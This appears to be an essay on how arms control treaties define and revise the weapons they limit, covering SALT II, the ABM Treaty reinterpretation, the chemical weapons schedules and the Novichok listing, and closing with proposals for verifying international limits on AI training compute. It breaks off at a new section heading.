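In SALT II the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to flight-test or deploy new types of ICBM, except for one new light missile each. The text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defines a missile as new if its number of stages or type of propellant differed from those of missiles flight-tested by 1 May 1979. A missile was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed from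 theirs by "in excess of five percent". Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the equipment that releases them and any decoys.

Limiting several measurements restricts a missile designer more than limiting any one of them. A missile 5 percent longer and 5 percent wider has about 16 percent more volume, but filling that space with fuel would push its launch weight past the limit. SALT II also tightened the Interim Agreement's loose rule on silos by capping the increase in volume at 32 percent, roughly what a silo gains if it is made 15 percent wider but no deeper.

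The negotiators also agreed that a missile made lighter by removing warheads would not count as a new type. To stop either side from endlessly redesigning its one permitted new missile, they fixed its main measurements after the 25th test launch, or before deployment if that came sooner.

Each side could check these rules with its own satellites and by tracking test flights, without knowing what the other side intended. Disputes were still possible because each had to estimate the other's throw-weight from a distance. The rules also did not limit guidance, so a missile could become accurate enough to threaten silos without changing its dimensions.

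SALT II defined heavy bombers more generally, naming the existing types and adding any future type that could carry out the same mission "in a manner similar or superior". An aircraft built on a heavy bomber's design could be left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features, visible to satellites, that showed it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 tanker aircraft such features within six months of the treaty taking effect.

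Although the Senate never approved SALT II, the United States observed its terms until May 1986, when President Reagan announced that it would stop, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian.

### Defining a chemical weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. It treats all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the types and quantities must fit those purposes. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, calls this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is therefore lawful for purifying drinking water but is a chemical weapon when put in a bomb. The ban will also cover poisons not yet invented if someone makes them for use as weapons.

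Inspectors cannot directly observe what a chemical is meant for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention adds lists, called schedules, of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the text published by the OPCW (2019). A new, unlisted nerve agent is therefore still illegal, although inspectors are less likely to find it. The parties can add it to a list without rewriting the ban.

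The condition about quantities gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory might need a few grams of a poison to test gas masks, but it would struggle to justify having fifty tonnes. Small amounts are still hard to judge, because research on defending against a poison can look much like research on using it.

### Banning a laser by its designed effect

The protocol on blinding lasers combines a named technology with an intended effect. The United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* (1995) bans using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions.

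Nine months earlier the United States had opposed any such protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties it would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The final wording met much of this objection by still allowing lasers that attack optical equipment. Armies must take precautions against blinding people with their other lasers, but the ban does not cover incidental blinding.

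A laser built to destroy a camera may also be able to destroy an eye, so its legality depends on what its designers intended. The best evidence of that intent would be in design papers and training manuals, but the protocol provides no inspectors to look for it. The protocol also doesn't prohibit developing or making blinding lasers.

The encyclopedia entry *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties as of April 2018 and describes the ban as preceding the weapon's use in battle. The timing made the ban easier to accept because no army yet depended on blinding lasers. The protocol is therefore weak evidence that a rule based on effects could restrain a weapon that states badly wanted.

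### The ABM Treaty and "other physical principles"

When the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972, these defences consisted of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, but both countries were also studying lasers. Article II of the ABM Treaty therefore defined an ABM system by its purpose, "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or parts of them in flight, and listed the three existing components after the words "currently consisting of". Article III allowed deployment only at specified fixed sites. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

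Agreed Statement D, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, dealt with future systems "based on other physical principles". If either side created components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" in the consultative body and would need to be agreed as an amendment.

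On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television that the ABM Treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) reports that the announcement surprised Secretary of State George Shultz. Eight days later Shultz called the new, "broad" reading "fully justified" but said that SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme, would keep to the older, "narrow" one.

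In practice, the dispute was over whether the United States could test lasers and similar weapons in space. Both readings allowed laboratory research and the testing of fixed lasers on land, and both barred the deployment of such weapons without Soviet agreement. The broad reading also allowed the United States to develop and test them "regardless of basing mode", in the words of an administration document in the Reagan Library. Realistic tests would show whether the weapons worked but would also bring the United States closer to a rapid breakout from the treaty.

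Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the main case for the broad reading. He argued that an ABM system had to serve the stated function and consist of the kinds of component that existed in 1972. By that definition a laser was not an ABM system, so Article V did not ban testing one in space. Only Agreed Statement D limited lasers, and it covered only deployment. Sofaer added that Statement D would be redundant if other articles already banned deploying such weapons. *Weighing the Evidence*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation that supported SDI, similarly argued that the treaty was at best ambiguous and treated advanced technologies differently from traditional ones.

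Defenders of the narrow reading answered that the word "currently" would be pointless if the list of components were complete. Statement D used the term "ABM systems" for systems based on other physical principles, so a laser could be an ABM system and Article V applied to it. Statement D mattered mainly for fixed lasers on land, which Article V left the parties free to test. Raymond Garthoff, an American negotiator, said the treaty contained other redundancies and no rule forbade them.

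The negotiating record mostly supports the narrow reading too. The original American draft of Article V expressly covered "other devices to perform the functions of" the three known components. The Soviets proposed shorter wording without that phrase. On 15 September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that the shorter text still meant "any type of present or future components", and the Americans accepted it.

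The best evidence for Sofaer's view is that Soviet negotiators kept objecting to limits on future systems that autumn. Harbour thinks they were objecting to a separate American proposal on fixed lasers, and were worried that a general definition might cover their air defences. But Harbour acknowledges that the record is ambiguous, because each side was trying to learn about the other's laser research while hiding its own. The transparency–security trade-off thus affected drafting as well as monitoring, since neither side wanted to describe the weapons it was agreeing to limit.

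Later conduct also favoured the narrow reading. American reports to Congress from 1979 to 1985 applied the ban on space-based testing to new technologies. In April 1983 a senior Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, said the ban covered lasers. Of the main American negotiators, only Paul Nitze, by then a Reagan adviser, adopted the broad reading. The text, the record and the conduct make the narrow reading much stronger than the broad one.

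### How the dispute ended

Political support mattered as well as legal argument. In a memorandum that October, Nitze (1985) urged the administration to assure Congress and American allies, whose support it needed, that it would not expand SDI. In his directive (Federation of American Scientists, *NSDD 192*), Reagan called the question of the treaty's exact boundaries "moot" as long as the programme received the support it needed.

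Some officials wanted to go further. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger later asked Reagan to restructure SDI at once under the broad reading and to approve phased deployment, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting*. At another meeting, he complained that the existing structure was already hurting the programme. The Delta 181 test was originally meant to intercept a target but had been "redesigned to miss", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*.

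In fiscal years 1987 and 1988, however, Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading. Senators also objected that a president could not tell them a treaty meant one thing and later decide that it meant another. In May 1988 they attached a condition to the INF Treaty that barred future presidents from reinterpreting it in ways that contradicted the testimony of administration witnesses.

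The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading on 13 July 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. Administration policy applied the ban on mobile and space-based systems "without regard to the technology utilized" (Federation of American Scientists, 1996).

Even the narrow reading left difficult questions. The treaty did not define "component", so it was unclear when a new sensor went from helping a radar to replacing it. It was also unclear whether a device that smashed missiles with pellets used a new physical principle, since a slingshot works in much the same way. SDI's managers stayed within their version of the narrow reading by limiting the power and sensitivity of equipment, leaving parts unconnected, and not aiming at objects on ballistic paths. Two years into the dispute, the Federation of American Scientists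 argued that the phrase "capable of substituting for" gave too little guidance and that the treaty needed periodic updating.

In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed on a numerical boundary between the treaty's limits on defences against long-range missiles and the defences it permitted against shorter-range ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, a defence with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second would be exempt if its owner never tested it against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Each country would still judge for itself whether faster interceptors complied. The agreements, which never took effect, also reused the phrase "other physical principles" for weapons in space.

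### Verification against coverage

Specific rules are usually easier to verify because a rival can measure an object without establishing what it is for. They are also easier to design around, since engineers know which features to avoid. General rules cover new means of doing the same thing, but a government can defend a suspicious weapon by claiming an innocent purpose. Checking that claim may require access to plans, cargo or software, so an agreement with general rules needs more transparency.

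Whether a state can deploy a new weapon while the parties are still discussing it matters as much as how broad the rule is. Under Agreed Statement D, neither side could deploy a new kind of defence until both had agreed on limits, so delay worked against the state that had built it. New START's clause on "new kinds" of weapon allowed deployment to go ahead during the discussion.

Better wording could have prevented much of the 1985 dispute. If the American negotiators had kept their phrase about "other devices", Sofaer would have lost his main textual argument. But an administration determined to test lasers in space could still have given notice of withdrawal, as President George W. Bush later did. Clear wording makes it harder for a government to evade a limit while claiming to observe it, which matters most when a legislature or allies want the limit kept.

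### Combining the two kinds of rule

Drafters can combine a general prohibition with lists of measurable items and a quick way to change those lists. The prohibition covers weapons nobody has foreseen, and the lists give inspectors something definite to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to this design.

Suppose a treaty allows each side 700 long-range nuclear delivery vehicles, and a state with 690 develops an uncrewed aircraft that can drop a nuclear bomb 9,000 kilometres away. It builds 100 of them and says they are for relaying telephone calls.

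| Clause | Would the aircraft count? | Likely argument |
|---|---|---|
| Limits ballistic missiles and piloted bombers | No. The total stays at 690 | None about compliance, though the rival may leave the treaty |
| Limits aircraft "specifically designed" to deliver nuclear weapons | Only if the rival can establish what the designers intended | Why a telephone relay needs a bomb bay |
| Limits any means intended to deliver a nuclear weapon beyond 5,500 km | Yes, if the state intends to arm them | How many of the 100 are weapons |
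| Bars deployment of new kinds of delivery vehicle until the parties agree on limits | The state could not deploy them as weapons | Whether they are a new kind, and whether it may test them |
| Combines a general prohibition with lists | Yes, provisionally, from the first flight | Which aircraft deserve an exemption |

Under the combined design, the treaty would prohibit any long-range means of delivering nuclear weapons outside the limit of 700. Its list would include every uncrewed aircraft able to carry 500 kilograms beyond 5,500 kilometres, unless visible features showed it could not carry a bomb. The consultative body would have 90 days to exempt a model or change the threshold, and all the aircraft would count toward the limit in the meantime. The state would have room for only ten, so it would have to scrap other weapons or modify the remaining 90 aircraft.

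If the designers reduced the payload to 490 kilograms, the aircraft would no longer be on the list, but the prohibition would still apply to it. A rival that found a nuclear bomb on one would have clear evidence of a violation, but finding one would be hard, especially if the state could convert the aircraft in a few days.

The provisional count could also burden companies that actually relay telephone calls. A state that leads in uncrewed aircraft would have good reason to refuse such a clause, much as the United States preferred a weak clause on new kinds of weapon in New START.

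## Can a standing body keep an agreement up to date?

A treaty that relies on lists and definitions needs someone to revise them. Most arms control treaties give this job to a consultative body made up of delegations from each party. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to carry out the SALT I agreements. Its two commissioners met in Geneva at least twice a year and had held fifteen sessions by mid-1979, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

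### Clarifying a treaty and amending it

Consultative bodies can clarify terms, hear complaints about compliance, and agree on procedures for carrying out a treaty. None of this normally requires ratification, because the parties' obligations stay the same. An amendment changes the obligations, so it needs the same approval as the original treaty. The Standing Consultative Commission could discuss amendments but not adopt them.

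SALT I required the Soviet Union to dismantle an old launcher for each one it added at sea above a set number, but the commission had to define dismantling and set a deadline. Under procedures that Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed in July 1974, the owner had four months from the start of the new submarine's sea trials to dismantle the old launcher so thoroughly that restoring it would take longer than building a new one. The procedures were legally binding, but the administration sent them to Congress only for information because they added no new limits.

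New START explicitly let its parties use their commission to change the protocol, which contained the definitions and inspection rules, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Changing the form of a notification is plainly technical and raising the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers is plainly substantive, but changes to definitions are harder to classify. If the commission reworded a definition so that 50 of one party's missiles no longer counted, that party would gain as much as if its limit had risen to 750.

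| Body | Main powers | Decision rule | Secrecy | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (SALT I, ABM Treaty) | Compliance questions, clarifications, dismantling procedures | Agreement of both sides | Private unless both commissioners consented | Ended with the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) | Compliance questions, measures to make the treaty work better | Agreement of the parties | Private | Met in 2016 for the first time in 13 years and again in 2017; ended with the treaty in 2019 |
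| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (START I) | Compliance questions, technical changes, questions about new kinds of weapon | Agreement of the parties | Talks private, some agreements public | Ended with START I in 2009 |
| Joint Consultative Group (CFE Treaty) | Compliance and interpretation, lists of weapon types, minor technical changes | Consensus | Private | Russia stopped attending in 2015 |
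| Bilateral Consultative Commission (New START) | Compliance questions, technical changes, questions about new kinds of weapon | Agreement of both sides | Talks private, some agreements public | Last met in October 2021; the treaty expired in 2026 |

### Early disputes

In early 1976 the Soviet Union missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers. Before the Americans could complain, it admitted the delay, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more submarines with replacement launchers on sea trials until then. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner at the time, later told senators that this was a clear violation of the procedures, but that he did not believe the Soviet Union ever had more usable launchers than allowed.

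Other suspicions proved unfounded. In 1973 American intelligence found new silos at Soviet missile bases, which would have violated SALT I if they had been for missiles. The Soviet Union said they were for launch control, and the United States agreed after several years of discussion and further intelligence.

Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, credited these results partly to privacy, which let each side raise a suspicion without publicly accusing the other of cheating. But they were defending their own work while the Senate considered SALT II, and privacy also kept outsiders from judging the results. In September 1979 the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the Soviet Union had lied about finishing the dismantling in June 1976 and had taken until October. The State Department maintained that the Soviet Union had met the June deadline.

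The commission could not set a limit that the negotiators had failed to agree on. In early 1975 the United States complained that the Soviet SS-19 missile was too big to count as "light". But the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition, so the missile did not violate the agreement. The commissioners left the matter to the SALT II negotiators, who agreed on a boundary based on launch weight and throw-weight.

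### What is a test "in an ABM mode"?

The ABM Treaty barred both sides from giving their air defences the ability to stop strategic missiles and from testing those defences "in an ABM mode", but it did not define that phrase. In April 1972 the United States announced its own interpretation. A radar would count as tested in this way if, for example, it took measurements of a cooperating target vehicle as it re-entered the atmosphere. Radars used for range safety or for recording test data would be exempt.

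In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence observed what appeared to be a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet air defence system, tracking ballistic missiles during re-entry. The Soviets might have been starting to turn the SA-5 into a missile defence, or they might have been measuring the missiles' flight, which the American interpretation of the treaty allowed. The United States raised the matter in the commission in early 1975. The Soviets denied testing any air defence radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty did not restrict range instruments. The activity stopped soon afterwards.

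The commission then worked on a common definition, which the two governments adopted in an agreed statement dated 1 November 1978. Each side used the statement's criteria to judge whether a test gave an air defence or shorter-range missile defence the ability to stop strategic missiles. The text was still secret in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service.

American officials also had a rough rule of checking any of their own tests against the 1978 criteria if it involved a target faster than 2 kilometres per second or an interception above 40 kilometres.

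In 1979 Graybeal told senators that numerical limits on testing "in an ABM mode" could have encouraged the other side to design around them, and that general language often made it easier to challenge suspicious activity. But general language also let each side in the SA-5 dispute claim that its own reading was right.

### Separating two kinds of missile defence

The 1978 statement also left "strategic ballistic missiles" undefined. In 1972 both sides had understood the term to mean those limited by the Interim Agreement, including a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s that missile was out of service, but China's DF-3 could fly 3,500 kilometres. A defence built to stop the DF-3 might therefore fall under the ABM Treaty even if it had little chance of stopping an ICBM. The question became urgent after Iraq fired dozens of short-range missiles at Israel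 and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War.

The Clinton administration opened talks in the Standing Consultative Commission in November 1993, according to the Arms Control Association. It proposed that the ABM Treaty cover only interceptors that had been shown in tests to be able to destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. China's DF-3 missile reaches about 5 kilometres per second, and an ICBM at least 7. Russia wanted to lower the threshold to 3 kilometres per second, apply the same limit to the interceptor's own speed, and consider what a system could do as well as what it had done in tests. A new US Army interceptor with a speed of about 2.8 kilometres per second would have met Russia's limit on interceptor speed, but two designs the US Navy was considering, with speeds above 4, would have exceeded it.

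The negotiators settled the rules for slower interceptors in 1996 but remained deadlocked over faster ones. At Helsinki in March 1997, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on a framework and told their experts to finish the text, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997). The parties signed two agreed statements on 26 September.

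| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest permitted test target | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest permitted target range | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Basing in space | Not applicable: any space-based interceptor counts as "faster" | Banned |
| Who judges compliance | Nobody needs to, if tests stay within the limits | Each country, for its own systems |

The figure of 3 kilometres per second therefore separated slower interceptors from faster ones but did not cap their speed. The parties stated, in a text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1997), that the new rules for slower interceptors did not change the 1978 definition. A slower system that stayed within the limits no longer had to be checked against that definition.

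Some arms control advocates objected that an interceptor does not suddenly become useless when a target exceeds 5 kilometres per second. A warhead moving at that speed covers 500 kilometres in 100 seconds, and one moving at 7 kilometres per second takes about 71. A defence designed for the slower warhead would have 29 percent less time to stop the faster one, but might still succeed. Missile defence supporters worried instead that the United States would weaken its own systems to avoid arguments with Russia.

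The agreements never took effect. The Clinton administration at first described the talks as a clarification that did not need the Senate's consent. Many members of Congress disagreed, and some Republicans wanted to debate whether to keep the ABM Treaty at all. The House tried to withhold the commission's funding. In 1997 Clinton agreed to submit the demarcation agreements to the Senate, but only after Russia approved START II. Russia did so in 2000, but Clinton did not submit them, and they lost their purpose when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

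The package also included a memorandum making Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. This would have kept Soviet-era radars and a test range outside Russia within the treaty's rules. But some senators feared that having five parties instead of two would make the treaty almost impossible to amend, which mattered because many of them wanted larger American defences. The commission found a workable technical boundary, though it took almost four years and needed help from both presidents. Opposition within the United States then kept it from taking effect.

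### New START's commission stops meeting

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year. It routinely decided how many missile test flights the parties would exchange data about. It could also discuss Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile as "new kinds" of weapon, but only an amendment could bring them under the treaty's limits.

The Arms Control Association reported that in September 2021 Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States wanted to limit new kinds of intercontinental weapons. The United States pursued its wider aims in a separate dialogue on strategic stability.

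Russia, for its part, had complained since 2018 that it could not confirm that the United States had converted 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty. The commission was well suited to settle this complaint because it concerned an existing procedure, but it had not done so.

The pandemic interrupted the commission's meetings in 2020, and they resumed in October 2021. The next session was due to open in Cairo on 29 November 2022, with both the resumption of inspections and the American conversions on the agenda, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Russia called it off the day before. PBS's *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks* reported that the Russian foreign ministry gave no reason, but *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022) reported that Ryabkov cited technical concerns. *How the war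 in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control* (Pifer, 2023) treats the cancellation as an effect of the war. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing both to convene the commission and to allow inspections. Russia suspended the treaty the next month, and the commission never met again.

Some of its work could continue without a treaty. *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (Albertson, 2026) proposes that the two countries exchange data twice a year, keep a shorter list of notifications, and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They could agree to this in ordinary strategic stability talks. The proposal would make the remaining forces more predictable but would not limit them.

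### Adding Novichok to the chemical lists

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has updated its rules more successfully. On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon. But Novichoks were not on the convention's lists, so the declaration rules for listed chemicals did not apply to them.

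The convention lets its members change these lists without amending the treaty. Any member can propose a change, which the OPCW's director-general evaluates. The Executive Council of 41 member states then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides. It tries to reach consensus but can adopt a change by a two-thirds majority, and the result binds every member without a new ratification.

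The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents on 16 October 2018, and the council recommended this on 14 January 2019. Russia objected, which sent the decision to the conference. Russia had also made a proposal, which it later narrowed. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. This was the first time the members had added chemicals to the lists. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack.

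Most of the delay came before any government proposed a change, which was needed to start the procedure. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the Novichok programme in 1992 and published chemical structures in 2008. Governments had some reason to keep quiet, because putting the structures on a public list could help others make the agents.

The new lists also had a gap. In August 2020, less than three months after they took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that the agent resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the lists. The convention's general ban still covered it, and because of that ban the convention can tolerate slow updates better than a treaty that relies on its lists alone.

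### Do these bodies only reflect relations between the parties?

Consultative bodies may make little difference themselves, working when governments want to cooperate and failing when they do not. Some of the record supports this. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, describes the Standing Consultative Commission as particularly active under President Carter and heavily downplayed in Reagan's first term, when public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The INF Treaty's commission met twice about Russia's prohibited missile without resolving the dispute. Lippert found that agreements between great-power rivals may fail when no outside body has a substantial role, but the rivals' distrust could explain both the failure and the lack of outside involvement.

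Other cases are hard to explain by relations between governments alone. The Standing Consultative Commission kept working through Reagan's first term, and in June 1985 it supplemented the 1978 statement with rules about operating air and missile defences at the same test range. OPCW members updated their lists while Britain and Russia were openly disputing the poisoning that had prompted the change. Hostile governments can still agree on technical questions when both want to keep the treaty and neither has to give up much.

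The most important political support is therefore a wish to keep the particular agreement, a wish that may last even when relations are generally poor. The 1997 agreements lacked that support in the US Senate, though American and Russian negotiators had agreed on them, and New START's commission later lost it in Moscow.

Expert advice helps most when every party can use it. The Standing Consultative Commission's advisers worked for their own governments, and the American delegation included an intelligence officer to protect secret sources. The OPCW's staff work for the organisation, so its members start from the same technical evaluation. A neutral staff is harder to create for nuclear weapons, because judging whether a treaty covers a missile may require secrets that the missile's owner will not share.

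The two-thirds rule probably mattered to the Novichok decision even though members did not need to vote. In June 2018 they had voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Russia therefore knew that an objection might delay a change without preventing it, so it had good reason to negotiate over what went on the lists.

Two rivals cannot outvote each other, so they depend more on a rule that bars a disputed weapon, or counts it toward the limit, until they agree. Governments accept majority decisions about chemicals more easily because they have already promised not to have chemical weapons. A nuclear power that let others decide which of its missiles counted could exceed its limit without building any more.

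## Would an agreement on advanced AI face the same problems?

No treaty limits advanced AI, but researchers have proposed several kinds. Many of these proposals concern compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI systems. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so inspectors would have something physical to count.

| What the agreement limits | Example of a rule | What a monitor has to establish |
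|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run above a set number of calculations | What data centres used their chips for |
| Chips | A ceiling on each country's stock of AI chips | Where the chips are |
| Capabilities | No system that can copy itself or carry out serious cyber attacks unaided | What a model can do, even if its owner hides it |
| Uses | No military strike without a human decision | How the armed forces make decisions |

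Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works with a cap on compute rather than on capabilities. Finke sees the appeal of limiting capabilities, since they are closest to the danger, but nobody has defined a capability limit that determined developers could not get around, and a compute cap is easier to verify.

### The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced further rounds, the next in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the subject of the dialogue "Super Intelligence", President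 Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called it AI. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,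 2026).

None of these steps limits what either country may build. They are closer to confidence-building measures, which make rivals more predictable without capping their forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suggest in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to such measures as a tool in the meantime.

### Can inspectors check AI without learning its secrets?

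Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in their "dead zone" of widely used technologies that are hard to classify as military or civilian. A military AI system may look just like a commercial one, because any sign of its purpose lies deep in its code. States would refuse to let others see that code, since even a limited look might reveal secrets about other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest governing what states do with AI instead of what they possess. But a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. A further weakness of the Shenzhen understanding is that a strike can look the same from outside whether or not an officer approved it.

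A cap on training compute avoids part of this problem. If it covers every large training run, inspectors do not have to decide whether a model is for a bank or an air force. They still have to distinguish large training runs from the other work the same chips do, such as answering customers' requests.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would begin by locating AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. The response times of new chips to servers around the world could also show roughly where the chips were, though a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its response. Because only a few companies can make the chips, Scher and Thiergart would track them from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres.

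The next step is compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator records the chips' work and shows that too little time is left over for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which can work 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 70 million of these, the other 2 million are too few for a forbidden run that needs 20 million. But ten such data centres would together have 20 million unconfirmed chip-hours, which could hide the forbidden run if it were split among them. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

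Inspectors could check the records without taking copies of a company's models by rerunning a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak. An agreement could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it and a link to the outside that was fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow to join a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code to check this limit. Like the scanner at the Soviet missile factory, both methods would let inspectors check one thing while revealing little else.

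*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and together they would cover each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Confirming that a finished chip matches its design |
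| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Proving from the traffic that the chips did nothing else |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to check that declared work accounts for all of it | Catching code and data designed to fool the checks |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Cheaters may employ few people, all of them loyal |
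| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Only the last layer is unilateral monitoring. The three technical layers are largely unbuilt, and as of July 2025 nobody had built the trusted data centres or tamper-proof enclosures that some of them need. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but judged at the time that a state could probably get around the technical layers until research made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work.

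Physical access can often substitute for missing technology, which makes Scher and Thiergart hopeful. But relying on access worsens the transparency–security trade-off, because a government that wanted an agreement before the confidential devices were ready would have to let a rival's inspectors see much more.

Limits on capabilities are even harder to verify. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm, whereas no comparable method can detect what harm an AI system might do. Inspectors could show that a model came from a training run below the cap and still not know whether it was dangerous.

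### How quickly would a compute cap lose force?

Finke points out that a compute cap would not stop AI from improving, because better algorithms and training data let developers achieve more with the same number of calculations. MIRVs weakened the 1972 launcher limits in much the same way.

The speed of this improvement matters a great deal, and it could change during an agreement. Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every 12 months. The parties cap training runs at 100 units because they consider anything more capable too dangerous. A year later, a developer can build a system they considered too dangerous with just over 50 units, and a lawful run of 100 units can do what once took 200. After five years, it can do what once took 3,200.

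Earlier treaty bodies took 20 months to add Novichok agents to the chemical weapons lists and almost four years to agree on a boundary between two kinds of missile defence. The table shows how much more a training run at the cap could achieve after delays of that length.

| Compute needed halves every | After 20 months | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 times | 256 times | 1,024 times |
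| 12 months | 3.2 times | 16 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | 1.8 times | 4 times | 5.7 times |

According to Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2023 paper by Baker on lessons from nuclear verification stressed both quick detection and fast updating of the rules as technology changes. One way to keep the rules current would be a cap that fell every year unless the parties agreed otherwise. A deadlock in the consultative body would then tighten the limit instead of letting it become outdated.

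But a falling cap is harder to monitor. If the compute needed halves every year, a run that takes 32,000 chips today would take 1,000 of the same chips in five years. The treaty would eventually have to cover smaller operations than the ones Baker and colleagues designed their layers for, which use thousands of chips for several months. That would bring inspectors into many more companies and perhaps universities, and expose more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

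Developers could also shift their effort to whatever the treaty left out. A cap on a model's initial training does not limit later training or the compute the finished model uses to work through a problem. Scher and Thiergart accept that a future agreement may have to cover both.

### Why might a pause become harder to keep?

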